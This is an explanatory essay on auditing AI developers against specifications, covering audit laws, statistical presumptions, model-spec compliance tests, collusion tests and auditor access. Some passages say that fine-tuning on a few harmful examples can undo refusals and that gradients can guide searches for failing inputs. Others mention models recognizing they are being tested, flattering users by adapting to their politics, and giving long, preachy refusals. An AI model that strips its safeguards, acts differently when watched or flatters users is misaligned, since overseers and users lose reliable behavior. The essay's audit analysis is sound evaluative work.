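# Auditing AI Developers for Compliance with a Specification: What an Auditor Can Verify and What It Costs

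## What a compliance audit of an AI developer is, and who requires one

In a compliance audit of an AI developer, an independent auditor gathers evidence about a company that builds or operates an AI system, and about the system itself, then decides whether they meet requirements set in advance. Together, these requirements form the specification. They may come from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own published promises. A criterion is a single requirement worded so that a system or a company can pass or fail it.

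Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, similarly define auditing as the systematic evaluation of an AI system, its development and its behavior against predetermined criteria. They compare it with oversight of the American car industry. Federal regulators hold vehicles to safety and emissions rules, the Environmental Protection Agency checks the fuel economy manufacturers report, and outside auditors test the claims manufacturers make to win customers. In each case, the auditor knows before starting what would count as a failure.

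A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as what share of a set of hacking exercises it completes, without setting a pass mark. An auditor can still use the result as evidence. For example, if a developer has promised to tighten security around any model that completes more than half of the exercises, and a model completes 60%, the auditor can check whether the developer tightened security.

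Public debate often fails to distinguish audits from evaluations. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) uses "third-party assessment" for a range of practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. The paper adds that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remain notoriously difficult to build. An audit has the same problem wherever a criterion depends on a measurement, because a precise pass mark doesn't fix a test that measures the wrong thing.

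### Three kinds of specification

Some rules concern what the system outputs, such as a rule that a hiring tool must not rank men above equally qualified women. An auditor can check this rule by submitting applications and comparing the rankings, without knowing how the developer built the tool. The evidence consists of queries, each of which is one input sent to the system and the output it returns.

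Other rules cover how the developer built the system. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets requirements for the data used to develop "high-risk" systems. An auditor can learn little about compliance with such rules from a system's outputs, because the system may answer questions well even if its makers were careless with its training data. The auditor needs training records, access to the data or a sample of it, and a way to confirm that both belong to the system customers are using now.

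Other rules govern what the company does. In Illinois, a large developer will have to publish any material change to its safety framework, with a justification, within 30 days. If staff changed the framework in March but didn't publish the change until June, an auditor couldn't discover this by querying the model. The auditor would have to read version histories and internal messages, and probably talk to the people involved.

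Cen and Alur favor testing systems from the outside wherever possible, but they acknowledge that such tests cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer follows best practices. Most real specifications cover both a system's behavior and its developer's practices, so an auditor with only one kind of evidence can judge compliance with only part of such a specification.

### Auditors, timing, access and error

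Cen and Alur sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor works for the organization under audit. An external auditor is independent of the organization but works under contract to it. A third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit, is independent and was not hired by the organization. American lawmakers use the words more loosely. The "third party" in the Illinois law is a firm that the developer picks and pays, which makes it an external auditor in Cen and Alur's terms.

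Audits can take place before or after deployment, when a developer makes a system available for use. A prospective audit examines a system before its release or after a major modification, or tests it on situations that have not yet arisen. A retrospective audit examines past behavior and records. Before release, an auditor has no user complaints or incident logs to read. Waiting until after release can provide that evidence, but any harm may already have happened.

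An auditor can have one of three levels of access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some intermediate information, such as the probabilities the system assigns to possible outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its internal activations (the values it computes while producing an answer).

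An auditor with any level of access can make two kinds of error. A false pass certifies a developer that did not comply, which leaves the public exposed. A false fail faults a developer that did comply, which may then needlessly lose money or customers or have to delay a release. With a fixed body of evidence, the auditor can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. For example, requiring stronger proof before clearing a developer leads to fewer false passes but more false fails. To reduce both, the auditor needs more or better evidence, which someone has to pay for.

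When evidence is thin, the outcome also depends heavily on the presumption, which is the verdict the auditor keeps unless the evidence is strong enough to overturn it. An auditor who presumes compliance and learns little will pass nearly every developer. Cen and Alur compare this to legal procedure, where the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to overturn the presumption. A legislature that orders an audit without specifying the presumption leaves much of the outcome to the auditor.

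### Who requires an audit as of December 2026

Few laws have required anyone to audit an AI system, and several that people call audit laws require only publication or let the developer assess itself.

| Law, bill or promise | Whom it covers | Outside audit? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated hiring tools | Yes, before first use and every year | In force |
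| EU Digital Services Act | Very large online platforms and search engines | Yes, every year | In force |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | AI systems in the Act's high-risk class | For some systems; for others the provider assesses itself | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | No, disclosure | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Frontier AI developers | No, disclosure | Enacted |
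| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier AI developers with revenue above $500 million | Yes, every year | Enacted; audits start in 2028 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Frontier AI developers, in tiers by size | Yes for large developers, in the July 2026 version | Bill, since revised |
| White House accord | Six companies | Yes, by promise | Voluntary; hiring due by 31 December 2026 |

The two laws already in force that require outside audits predate the current concern with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. New York City's 2021 law requires an independent auditor to test a hiring tool for bias under the city's own rules, with a summary made public. Penalties run up to $1,500 per instance. The Digital Services Act of 2022 covers AI only where platforms and search engines use it. Their providers must hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the Act's due-diligence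 chapter, and no auditor may serve the same provider for more than ten years in a row. The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover. Besides the outside audit, providers must assess their own systemic risks internally.

The EU AI Act provides for outside audits but does not require one for every high-risk system. A high-risk system must undergo a "conformity assessment" before it goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. According to Cen and Alur, either the provider performs this assessment internally or a notified body (an outside organization with official authority to certify products) does. Who performs it depends on whether harmonized standards or common specifications exist for the system. The GW Regulatory Studies Center emphasizes internal assessment and describes the European regime as one that relies on the manufacturer's own declaration of conformity.

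These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for one group of systems and 2 August 2028 for another (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

#### California, New York and Illinois

American states have moved toward a common approach to regulating frontier developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks. In these documents, a developer sets out how it will assess and limit the most serious risks of its models, and it must then publish and implement the framework. California acted first, with SB 53. *What is California's AI safety law*, from Brookings, describes that law as choosing transparency and disclosure over direct controls on what models may do. New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same pattern.

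Neither state requires an outside audit, though a developer in either can face a penalty for breaking the rules. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), groups both statutes, along with portions of the EU AI Act, with laws that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, advocates had pushed for audits in both states, but neither final law included them.

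The Illinois law's definitions, thresholds and structure closely track those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main addition is the audit, which Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a significant new obligation "with no analog in California or New York law."

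The Illinois *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026, requires some AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The requirement covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the preceding year. It takes effect on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the fee may not depend on the result.

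The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may require that the review take place on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied," describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

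The audit covers only one section of the Act, so its scope is narrower than the Act's title suggests. Most of the rules in that section concern company conduct. The developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, review it at least once a year, and publish a report with each new model. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The mandatory audit does not cover the rules on reporting incidents to the state and protecting whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

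The developer writes the framework, and therefore much of the specification that the auditor will apply. The Act lists ten topics that a framework must address, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, but it sets no thresholds itself. A company that consistently observes lenient thresholds could therefore pass, while one that sometimes misses stricter thresholds could fail.

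The Act also does not require an audit before release. A developer must publish a report on a new model before or at deployment, but audits happen yearly, so a model could be in public use for months before an auditor examines how the developer handled it.

Other laws of 2026 deal with the auditors. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California measures. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for "independent verification organizations," the usual American term for private bodies that would check AI developers. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. California has thus begun to regulate who may audit AI systems, though its frontier law does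 not require developers to hire an auditor.

#### The federal bills

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan House bill, and in September 2026 LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* record still had it pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, in its *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), laid out two layers of outside scrutiny for that original version:

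- Large developers, with gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over 36 months, would undergo an annual independent compliance audit.
- Very large developers, with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also retain a federally licensed verification organization. It would assess continuously whether their safeguards achieve an acceptable level of protection, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

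The annual auditor would check whether the developer did what the rules and its own framework require, while the licensed verifier would judge whether the safeguards are good enough. The verifier could therefore fault a developer that follows its own lenient framework, even though an Illinois audit could clear that developer. But the verifier's criterion is much vaguer, because there is no agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster.

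In September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told lawmakers that the company supported the bill's audit mandate. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that the company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind.

The original bill would also have barred states from imposing their own duties on frontier transparency and third-party auditing, and Trahan's summary named the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that by 4 December 2026 Trahan had proposed a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in place and set no binding federal safety standards. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original, had not formally joined it.

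Two competing proposals appeared the same week. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, like the revised FRONTIER Act, relies on independent verification organizations, but it also requires approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies. This is closer to third-party auditing in Cen and Alur's sense, because the company would not choose its examiner.

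If Congress enacts an audit requirement, developers might be able to follow it instead of the Illinois one, even if Congress does not override state law. The Illinois legislation lets a developer comply through a federal regime that state officials have designated as equivalent. One condition is that the regime include independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

#### The companies' own promise

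The nearest deadline comes from an accord, not a statute. President Trump and six AI companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, in September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It gave no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic).

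Each company has pledged that by 31 December 2026 it will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for completing the audits. A company could therefore fulfil its pledge to hire an auditor by signing a contract in December 2026, even if it receives no findings for years.

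The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the technical controls in place, a month after the auditors are due to arrive. Until a company has written those standards, its auditor can study the controls and measure how well they work, but has no criteria under the accord for passing or failing them.

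## Turning the specification into something that can be passed or failed

Before an audit can begin, each requirement in a law or company policy has to become a criterion. Cen and Alur write a criterion as a single inequality. A system f complies with a requirement g when

g(f) ≤ 0

The function f represents the system. It takes an input x, such as a job application or a prompt, and returns an output f(x). The function g takes the whole system and returns one number, which measures how far the system is over the limit. The system fails if this number is above zero. The auditor never observes g(f) directly, because that would require knowing the system's output for every input the requirement covers. Instead, the auditor tries to infer from limited evidence whether g(f) is above zero.

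### Three requirements written as formulas

Suppose a chatbot must not give children answers above a certain level of harm. This is a limit on the system's worst output:

g(f) = max ℓ(f(x), x) − η, over every x in S

S is the set of inputs the rule covers, here all prompts a child might send. The loss function ℓ scores how bad an output is for a given input, and η is the highest score allowed. If harm is scored from 0 to 1, η is 0.2 and the worst answer scores 0.3, then g(f) is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 and the chatbot fails, however good its other answers are.

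Other requirements limit the gap between groups. For a hiring tool that outputs 1 to select an applicant and 0 to reject one, Cen and Alur write:

g(f) = | E[f(x) | G₁] − E[f(x) | G₂] | − η

E[f(x) | G₁] is the average output for applicants in group G₁, which for this kind of tool is the share it selects. The absolute value makes the gap count in either direction, and η is now the largest gap allowed. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, it fails when η is 0.05 and passes when η is 0.15. The averages also depend on which applicants the auditor considers, since a tool can select groups at similar rates among engineers but not among nurses.

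The last of their examples requires a system to treat similar people similarly:

g(f) = max D(f(x), f(x′)) / d(x, x′) − L, over every pair x and x′

Here d measures how different two applicants are, D measures how different their results are, and L is the largest permitted ratio of D to d. If two applicants differ by 0.1 in qualifications but by 0.3 in score, the ratio is 3, and with L set at 2 the tool fails. Most of the difficulty is in choosing d, which the formula requires but doesn't define. If d counts a two-year break from work as a difference between applicants, the tool is allowed to mark down parents who took leave, but if d ignores the break, the same markdown is a violation.

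These requirements also differ in how an auditor can test them. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law*, Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan (2022) imagine a travel site that says it ranks flights by cost. One expensive flight listed above a cheaper one proves the claim false. Finding no such pair proves it true only if the auditor has checked every possible input, which is impossible for a system that takes in photographs. Similarly, one counterexample is enough to fail a system on the rule for similar people or the limit on the worst output, but a sample without one leaves some doubt. No single case can settle whether the gap between group averages is too large. The auditor has to estimate the gap from a sample, and the margin of error can lead them to fail a compliant system or pass a non-compliant one.

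### What the auditor has to fix in advance

Turning the formula into an audit requires choosing the evidence, a decision rule, a tolerated error rate, and a set of assumptions. For a hiring tool, the evidence might be last year's applications and the tool's decisions on them. The decision rule determines which evidence leads to which verdict, for example "fail the tool if the estimated gap exceeds the limit by more than the margin of error." The tolerated error rate is how often the auditor accepts being wrong in a specified direction. The assumptions, which Cen and Alur call the model, connect the evidence to the system's general behavior. The usual assumption is that the applicants in the data resemble those the tool will evaluate.

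The assumptions are easy to overlook, but a rule's error rate can't be defined without them, because it depends on where the rule's data come from. They also determine how much access the auditor needs. Cen and Alur think black-box access may be enough for a hiring tool if the auditor knows the mix of applicants, since selection rates are easy to estimate from outputs. Checking whether a model has "unlearned" someone's data may take more knowledge of how the model works.

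Cen and Alur put the assumptions and the tolerated error first, then the decision rule, and only then evidence gathering. An auditor who saw the results before choosing the rule could pick one that gave the verdict they wanted.

### The presumption

The auditor's presumption corresponds to the null hypothesis in a statistical test. If the auditor presumes compliance, the null hypothesis is g(f) ≤ 0, and the developer's critics have to prove a violation. The burden of proof shifts to the developer if the auditor instead presumes non-compliance, g(f) > 0.

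Tests of this kind limit how often the auditor wrongly rejects the starting presumption. A 5% error rate therefore limits false fails if the auditor presumes compliance, and false passes if the auditor presumes non-compliance. A law that requires "95% confidence" without stating the presumption leaves unclear whether it protects the company from a false fail or the public from a false pass.

New York City's 2023 rules for its hiring law require auditors to calculate selection or scoring rates for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and their combinations, and then the "impact ratio" between groups. The rules require no further assessment. The auditor must use enough historical data for the audit to be "statistically significant," but the rules do not name the hypothesis that the data should be able to reject. Cen and Alur point out that data can significantly contradict a null hypothesis but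 cannot significantly confirm it. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, and the tool is fair, collecting more data will not produce the significant result the rules seem to require.

Suppose the pass mark is 0.8 for the ratio of women's selection rate to men's, so that g(f) is 0.8 minus the ratio. The table gives the 95% interval around each measured ratio, which is a range calculated by a method that captures the true ratio in about 95 samples out of 100. An auditor who presumes compliance fails the tool only if the whole interval is below 0.8, while one who presumes non-compliance passes it only if the whole interval is above 0.8. The presumption therefore decides the result whenever the interval includes 0.8.

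| Applicants in each group | Men and women selected | Ratio | 95% interval | Presuming compliance | Presuming non-compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 and 30 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 1.10 | Pass | Fail |
| 10,000 | 4,000 and 3,000 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 | Fail | Fail |
| 100 | 40 and 40 | 1.00 | 0.71 to 1.40 | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | 400 and 400 | 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.11 | Pass | Pass |

With 100 applicants in each group, the presumption determines each auditor's verdict, whether the tool selects women less often or treats both groups equally. The two auditors reach the same verdict when they have enough data.

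So if the auditor presumes compliance, a company that holds the 10,000 records in the second row and knows what they contain has a reason to hand over only 100. Cen and Alur make this point about the New York rules, which don't specify what period the data must cover. The rules also let a company leave out historical data, such as particular months, as long as it discloses the choice. They forbid auditors to use inferred race or sex, so a company that never asks applicants for these details has less usable data.

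Presuming non-compliance reverses the incentive, because a company with too little data now fails, even if it has no more to give. In the third row, the tool treats men and women identically and still fails. At those selection rates, an employer that treats both groups equally would need roughly 230 applicants in each to pass, and a small firm might never have that many. Cen and Alur do not recommend one presumption for every case. They suggest shifting the burden of proof to the company where it would otherwise be too heavy for the auditor. That seems right for a large developer that holds nearly all the evidence, but much less so for a firm that hires ten people a year.

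The rules also give no guidance on producing test data, such as made-up applications, which the auditor may use when historical data are too scarce. The auditor must explain how the test data were produced, but different sets of invented applicants can lead to different verdicts. The rules also don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, including the recruiter who reads the tool's scores, so the city has not fully defined f in Cen and Alur's notation.

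### Testing a model against a written description of good behavior

Some rules are harder to test than a selection rate, which is a number. Le Merrer and colleagues contrast two rules for a video site, one against showing advertisements to users who give an age below nine and one against showing those users shocking videos. A program can check the first rule. They consider the second impossible to turn into a true-or-false statement about inputs and outputs, because someone has to judge what is shocking.

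The documents that describe how AI developers want their language models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, are full of rules like the second. Researchers have tried to test models against these documents anyway, by splitting the text into separate requirements, writing prompts to stress-test each one, and having another language model grade the answers. Four examples are *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's own *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), and the conference paper *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026).

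| Study | What it tested | How it graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | 118 statements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google documents, 20 prompts each | The developer's own model answers yes or no | Compliance of 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI, 64% for Google |
| Zhang and colleagues | Five OpenAI models on prompts that set two values against each other | Majority vote of three models from three developers | At least one model flagged in 24% of randomly drawn scenarios |
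| Guo and Wolfe | 225 clauses of the Model Spec, 596 prompts | GPT-5 Thinking scores 1 to 7, and 6 or more passes | Compliance from 72% (GPT-4o) to 89% (GPT-5 Thinking) |
| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | 205 requirements from Anthropic and 197 from OpenAI, mainly in long adversarial conversations | Checks flagged conversations against the document | Violations down from 15.0% to 2.0% across Claude models and from 11.7% to 3.6% across GPT models |

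GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's prompts, which Guo and Wolfe describe as everyday and simple, but the conference paper found a violation rate of only 11.7% when it put the same model under adversarial pressure. The two tests counted different things and probably used different versions of the Model Spec. OpenAI's cutoff is also strict, since an answer that scores 5 out of 7 counts as non-compliant. "At most 10% violations" would therefore be a poor criterion unless it specified the prompts, the grader and the cutoff.

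Ahmed and colleagues used each developer's own model as the grader because they think a company's model should at least satisfy the company's specification as judged by the company's own grader. A developer would find it awkward to claim that its own grader is biased against it. But a model may share its grader's blind spots. In this case the choice of grader made little difference, since averaging over graders from three companies gave similar scores. The prompts are a bigger reason for caution, because the researchers generated them with GPT-4.1 and picked a set meant to draw out both good and bad answers. The percentages therefore do not show how often a model breaks its rules in ordinary use.

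Graders often disagree about whether an answer complies with a specification. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full Model Spec and asked each to label answers compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two graders agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when graders agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement arose because the graders interpreted the same principle differently.

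When graders disagree this much, the result depends heavily on the voting rule. Among the scenarios on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases by majority vote, but in 49.4% when one grader's objection was enough. An auditor could report either number from the same answers, which is a good reason to fix the voting rule beforehand.

When every model fails a test, the specification itself may be at fault. One prompt in the study asks for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. If a specification requires a model both to follow the user's instructions and to be honest, but doesn't state which takes priority, no answer can satisfy both requirements, and failing the developer gives the public no information about the model. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues report thousands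 of cases of direct contradiction or ambiguity. An auditor can use the same method before the audit to find the clauses that need rewriting.

Clear wording can also produce the wrong verdict. The Model Spec's clause on preventing imminent harm directed the assistant to disclaim expertise and offer only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which might save someone's life. They call this a failure to read the clause in its spirit. But the graders were applying the text they had, and an auditor who departs from the text whenever it seems unwise is no longer checking compliance with it. The developer should fix the clause instead. A rule about how to refuse requests (one sentence, a brief apology, no preaching) was easier to grade, and Claude models did badly on it because their refusals were long.

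OpenAI handles ambiguity by attaching a short note to each prompt that defines compliance for that prompt. If a bot is instructed to reply only with a single haiku and a user asks for three, the note specifies that anything but one haiku fails. The researchers check each note against invented answers that people have already labeled compliant or not. Guo and Wolfe say that the Model Spec should be enough in theory, but that the notes make grading more accurate. In practice, the notes become part of the specification, so an outside auditor who accepts them from the developer accepts the developer's reading of its own rules. The test is also thin, averaging fewer than three prompts per clause, and Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously because they don't account for how important or common each situation is.

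The improvement between generations of models is easier to believe, since both OpenAI's test and the conference paper found it. Its cause is less clear, because the conference paper could not separate the effect of training on the specification from the effects of better training in general or of models recognizing that they are being tested.

### Words such as "appropriate"

Safety frameworks raise the same difficulty and give the grader fewer examples to work from. Suppose a framework promises "appropriate safeguards" before the release of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The test could require a result, such as blocking 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests, or a procedure, such as a written assessment that a named executive approves before release. The auditor can check the procedure from dated records, but a company with a careless assessment would pass. The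 result is better evidence of safety, provided that the chosen requests resemble the ones real attackers would make.

Somebody has to choose between these before the audit. The developer has an incentive to choose leniently, but an auditor who makes the choice is writing part of the specification. Developers' own tests often don't address the question. For example, the document OpenAI published with its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex covers destructive actions on data, but Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, found no clear test of whether the model appropriately pauses to ask for clarification or approval.

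Chan, a researcher at the governance institute GovAI, also warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence could lead developers to write vaguer rules or drop the hard ones. That temptation is stronger when auditors presume compliance. They can then rarely prove that a safeguard was not "appropriate," so a vague word protects the company much as missing data would. A legislature could counter this by having auditors interpret unclear terms against the developer that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

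### Requiring the records an audit will need

A specification can also require a company to keep the evidence needed to audit it. Economists and computer scientists have worked out in detail how to do this for pricing algorithms, which online sellers use to set prices automatically. In simulations, some of these algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without any communication between sellers. American courts generally want evidence of an agreement before they find collusion, and in these cases there may be no agreement.

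Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose testing for regret instead. Regret is the extra profit a seller could have made, on average per round of sales, by consistently replacing some of its prices with others:

regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

T is the number of rounds and pₜ is the price charged in round t. The profit uₜ(p) is the price p minus the seller's cost, multiplied by the quantity the seller would have sold at that price in round t. The symbol σ stands for a replacement rule, such as "whenever you charged 0.60, charge 0.52," and the maximum is the value for the most profitable rule.

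A competing seller charges whatever earns it the most, given what its rivals charge, so its regret is close to zero. A colluding seller avoids undercutting its rivals. In the paper's example, two sellers with costs of 0.10 and 0.20 would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed, and 0.60 and 0.66 if they colluded. While the rival stays at 0.66, the first seller earns about 0.171 per round by charging 0.60 but could earn about 0.177 by charging 0.52, so its regret is about 0.006.

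The choice of replacement rules affects which sellers pass. A weaker and more common definition compares the seller's record only with the best single price it could have charged throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a seller can collude and still pass it. The seller charges 0.30 to customers it knows will not pay much and 0.66, the same as its rival, to everyone else. No single price would have earned it more, but replacing only the 0.66 with 0.60 would have.

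Calculating regret requires knowing what would have sold at other prices, which ordinary sales records don't show. The proposal therefore requires the algorithm to try every price occasionally, at random, and to log the probability it gave each price, the price it charged and the quantity it sold in each round. If the algorithm charges a certain price one time in twenty, the auditor counts each sale at that price twenty times, which gives the right figure on average. Any good pricing algorithm can be adapted to do this, though a few sales will be less profitable.

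The auditor then adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller only if the total is no more than twice a set limit. The margin grows when the algorithm has experimented too little, so a seller whose log has too little data fails. In effect, the auditor presumes non-compliance, but the seller knows in advance exactly which records will overturn that presumption.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement that a seller try every price, since it might have innocent reasons to avoid some. Where data are missing, the auditor assumes the worst for the seller. The auditor treats demand at an untried price as equal to demand at the nearest lower price the seller tried, which is the most it could be if customers buy less as prices rise. The seller passes only if its regret is low even then.

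A pass is weaker evidence than it seems because the auditor usually doesn't know the seller's costs and has to accept any cost within a plausible range. In the 2025 paper's simulation, two sellers with the same costs as before used a common learning algorithm for a million rounds and mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, well above competitive levels. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a limit of 0.006, an auditor who knew the true cost would flag the seller, but one who allowed for costs up to 0.30 would clear it. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market and requiring algorithms from outside companies to log the cost they were set up with.

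A pass also covers only the period in the log. A seller who tossed a coin to choose between a colluding algorithm and a competitive one would pass if the competitive one came up. A fail does not prove collusion, since an algorithm that is merely bad at setting prices also has high regret. Hartline and colleagues accept this because, they argue, good algorithms are readily available and a seller has no sound business reason to use a bad one.

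The amount of data required is a more practical obstacle. With 19 price levels, a limit of 0.006 and at least a 1% chance of trying each price, the paper's formula guarantees 95% reliability only after more than a trillion rounds. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but the paper describes the method as suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

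## Deciding what parts of the system to ask to see

Few specifications for AI systems list every record a developer must keep, as the pricing proposals do for sellers, so the auditor usually has to decide what to ask for and argue for it. Cen and Alur divide what an auditor could request into the training data, the training procedure, the model's structure without its weights, and the trained model itself. An auditor with all four could come close to rebuilding the system, so developers have good reason to resist a request for everything.

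### Data, procedure and structure

An auditor can check criteria about the training data by inspecting the data itself. If a specification bans child-abuse material from the training set, an auditor who finds some has proved a violation without querying the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who found such material, previously overlooked, in widely used data sets. The auditor can also use the data to check whether the developer balanced and cleaned what it collected. Sharing the data risks exposing people's private information and data-selection methods that rivals could copy.

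The training procedure is the set of choices behind the model. It includes the objective function, the quantity that training tries to maximize or minimize. Around 2017, one objective function in Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit might have pushed the company to justify or drop the weighting. But an auditor who saw the weighting in 2017 would still have had to guess its effect on the feed. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues consider the training procedure the part most likely to reveal trade secrets.

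A system's structure, or "skeleton," shows what goes into it, what comes out and how the parts connect. When Twitter published the skeleton of its recommendation algorithm, readers learned that half of a user's content came from accounts the user didn't follow. An auditor can use the skeleton to check some claims, such as a developer's claim that a hiring tool never receives applicants' ages. Without the weights, the auditor can't tell how much any input matters. Cen and colleagues expect this kind of disclosure to threaten small companies more than large ones, because small models are cheaper to imitate.

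None of these three determines how the finished system behaves. Training searches for weights that fit the data, but usually many different sets fit about equally well. Which set it finds depends partly on the random values it starts from.

Suppose that in a company's hiring records, every applicant with a career break also lacked a certain certificate, and the company rejected them all. One model might learn to reject people with career breaks, and another to reject people without the certificate. Both could come from the same data and code, and both would match the records perfectly. But they would give different results for an applicant with both a career break and the certificate, and only one of them would violate a rule against penalizing parental leave. Cen and Alur call this problem underspecification or model multiplicity. It is also why they expect strict rules about training data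 to fail to control behavior.

### The trained model

Testing the trained model avoids the problem if the auditor has the same model that customers use. With black-box access, the auditor can measure how the model responds to any input, including situations that haven't come up yet, but doesn't learn why it responds that way or what it does with inputs nobody tried. The developer reveals little, although Cen and colleagues suggest capping the number of queries because someone with unlimited queries could in theory reconstruct the model.

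Grey-box access gives more information per query. Suppose a hiring tool would accept a particular applicant 3% of the time. An auditor who can see the probabilities learns this from one query, while one who sees only the decisions could repeat the query 50 times and still have about a one-in-five chance of never seeing an acceptance. The risk to the developer is that evaluators can also analyze the probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

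White-box access lets an auditor run tests that queries can't replace. The auditor can calculate gradients, which show how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. A program can then use the gradients to guide its search for an input that makes the system fail. This is harder for text than for images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workarounds.

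The auditor can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the underlying knowledge, and training on a small number of harmful examples can undo the refusals. Fine-tuning therefore helps the auditor test compliance with a rule that the model must not have a dangerous ability, rather than a rule that it must not show one.

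Reading a model's activations can sometimes provide evidence that it doesn't behave in a certain way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. If a classifier can't predict from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model probably isn't doing this. The inference depends on the quality of the classifier, which may miss information that the model stores in an unexpected form.

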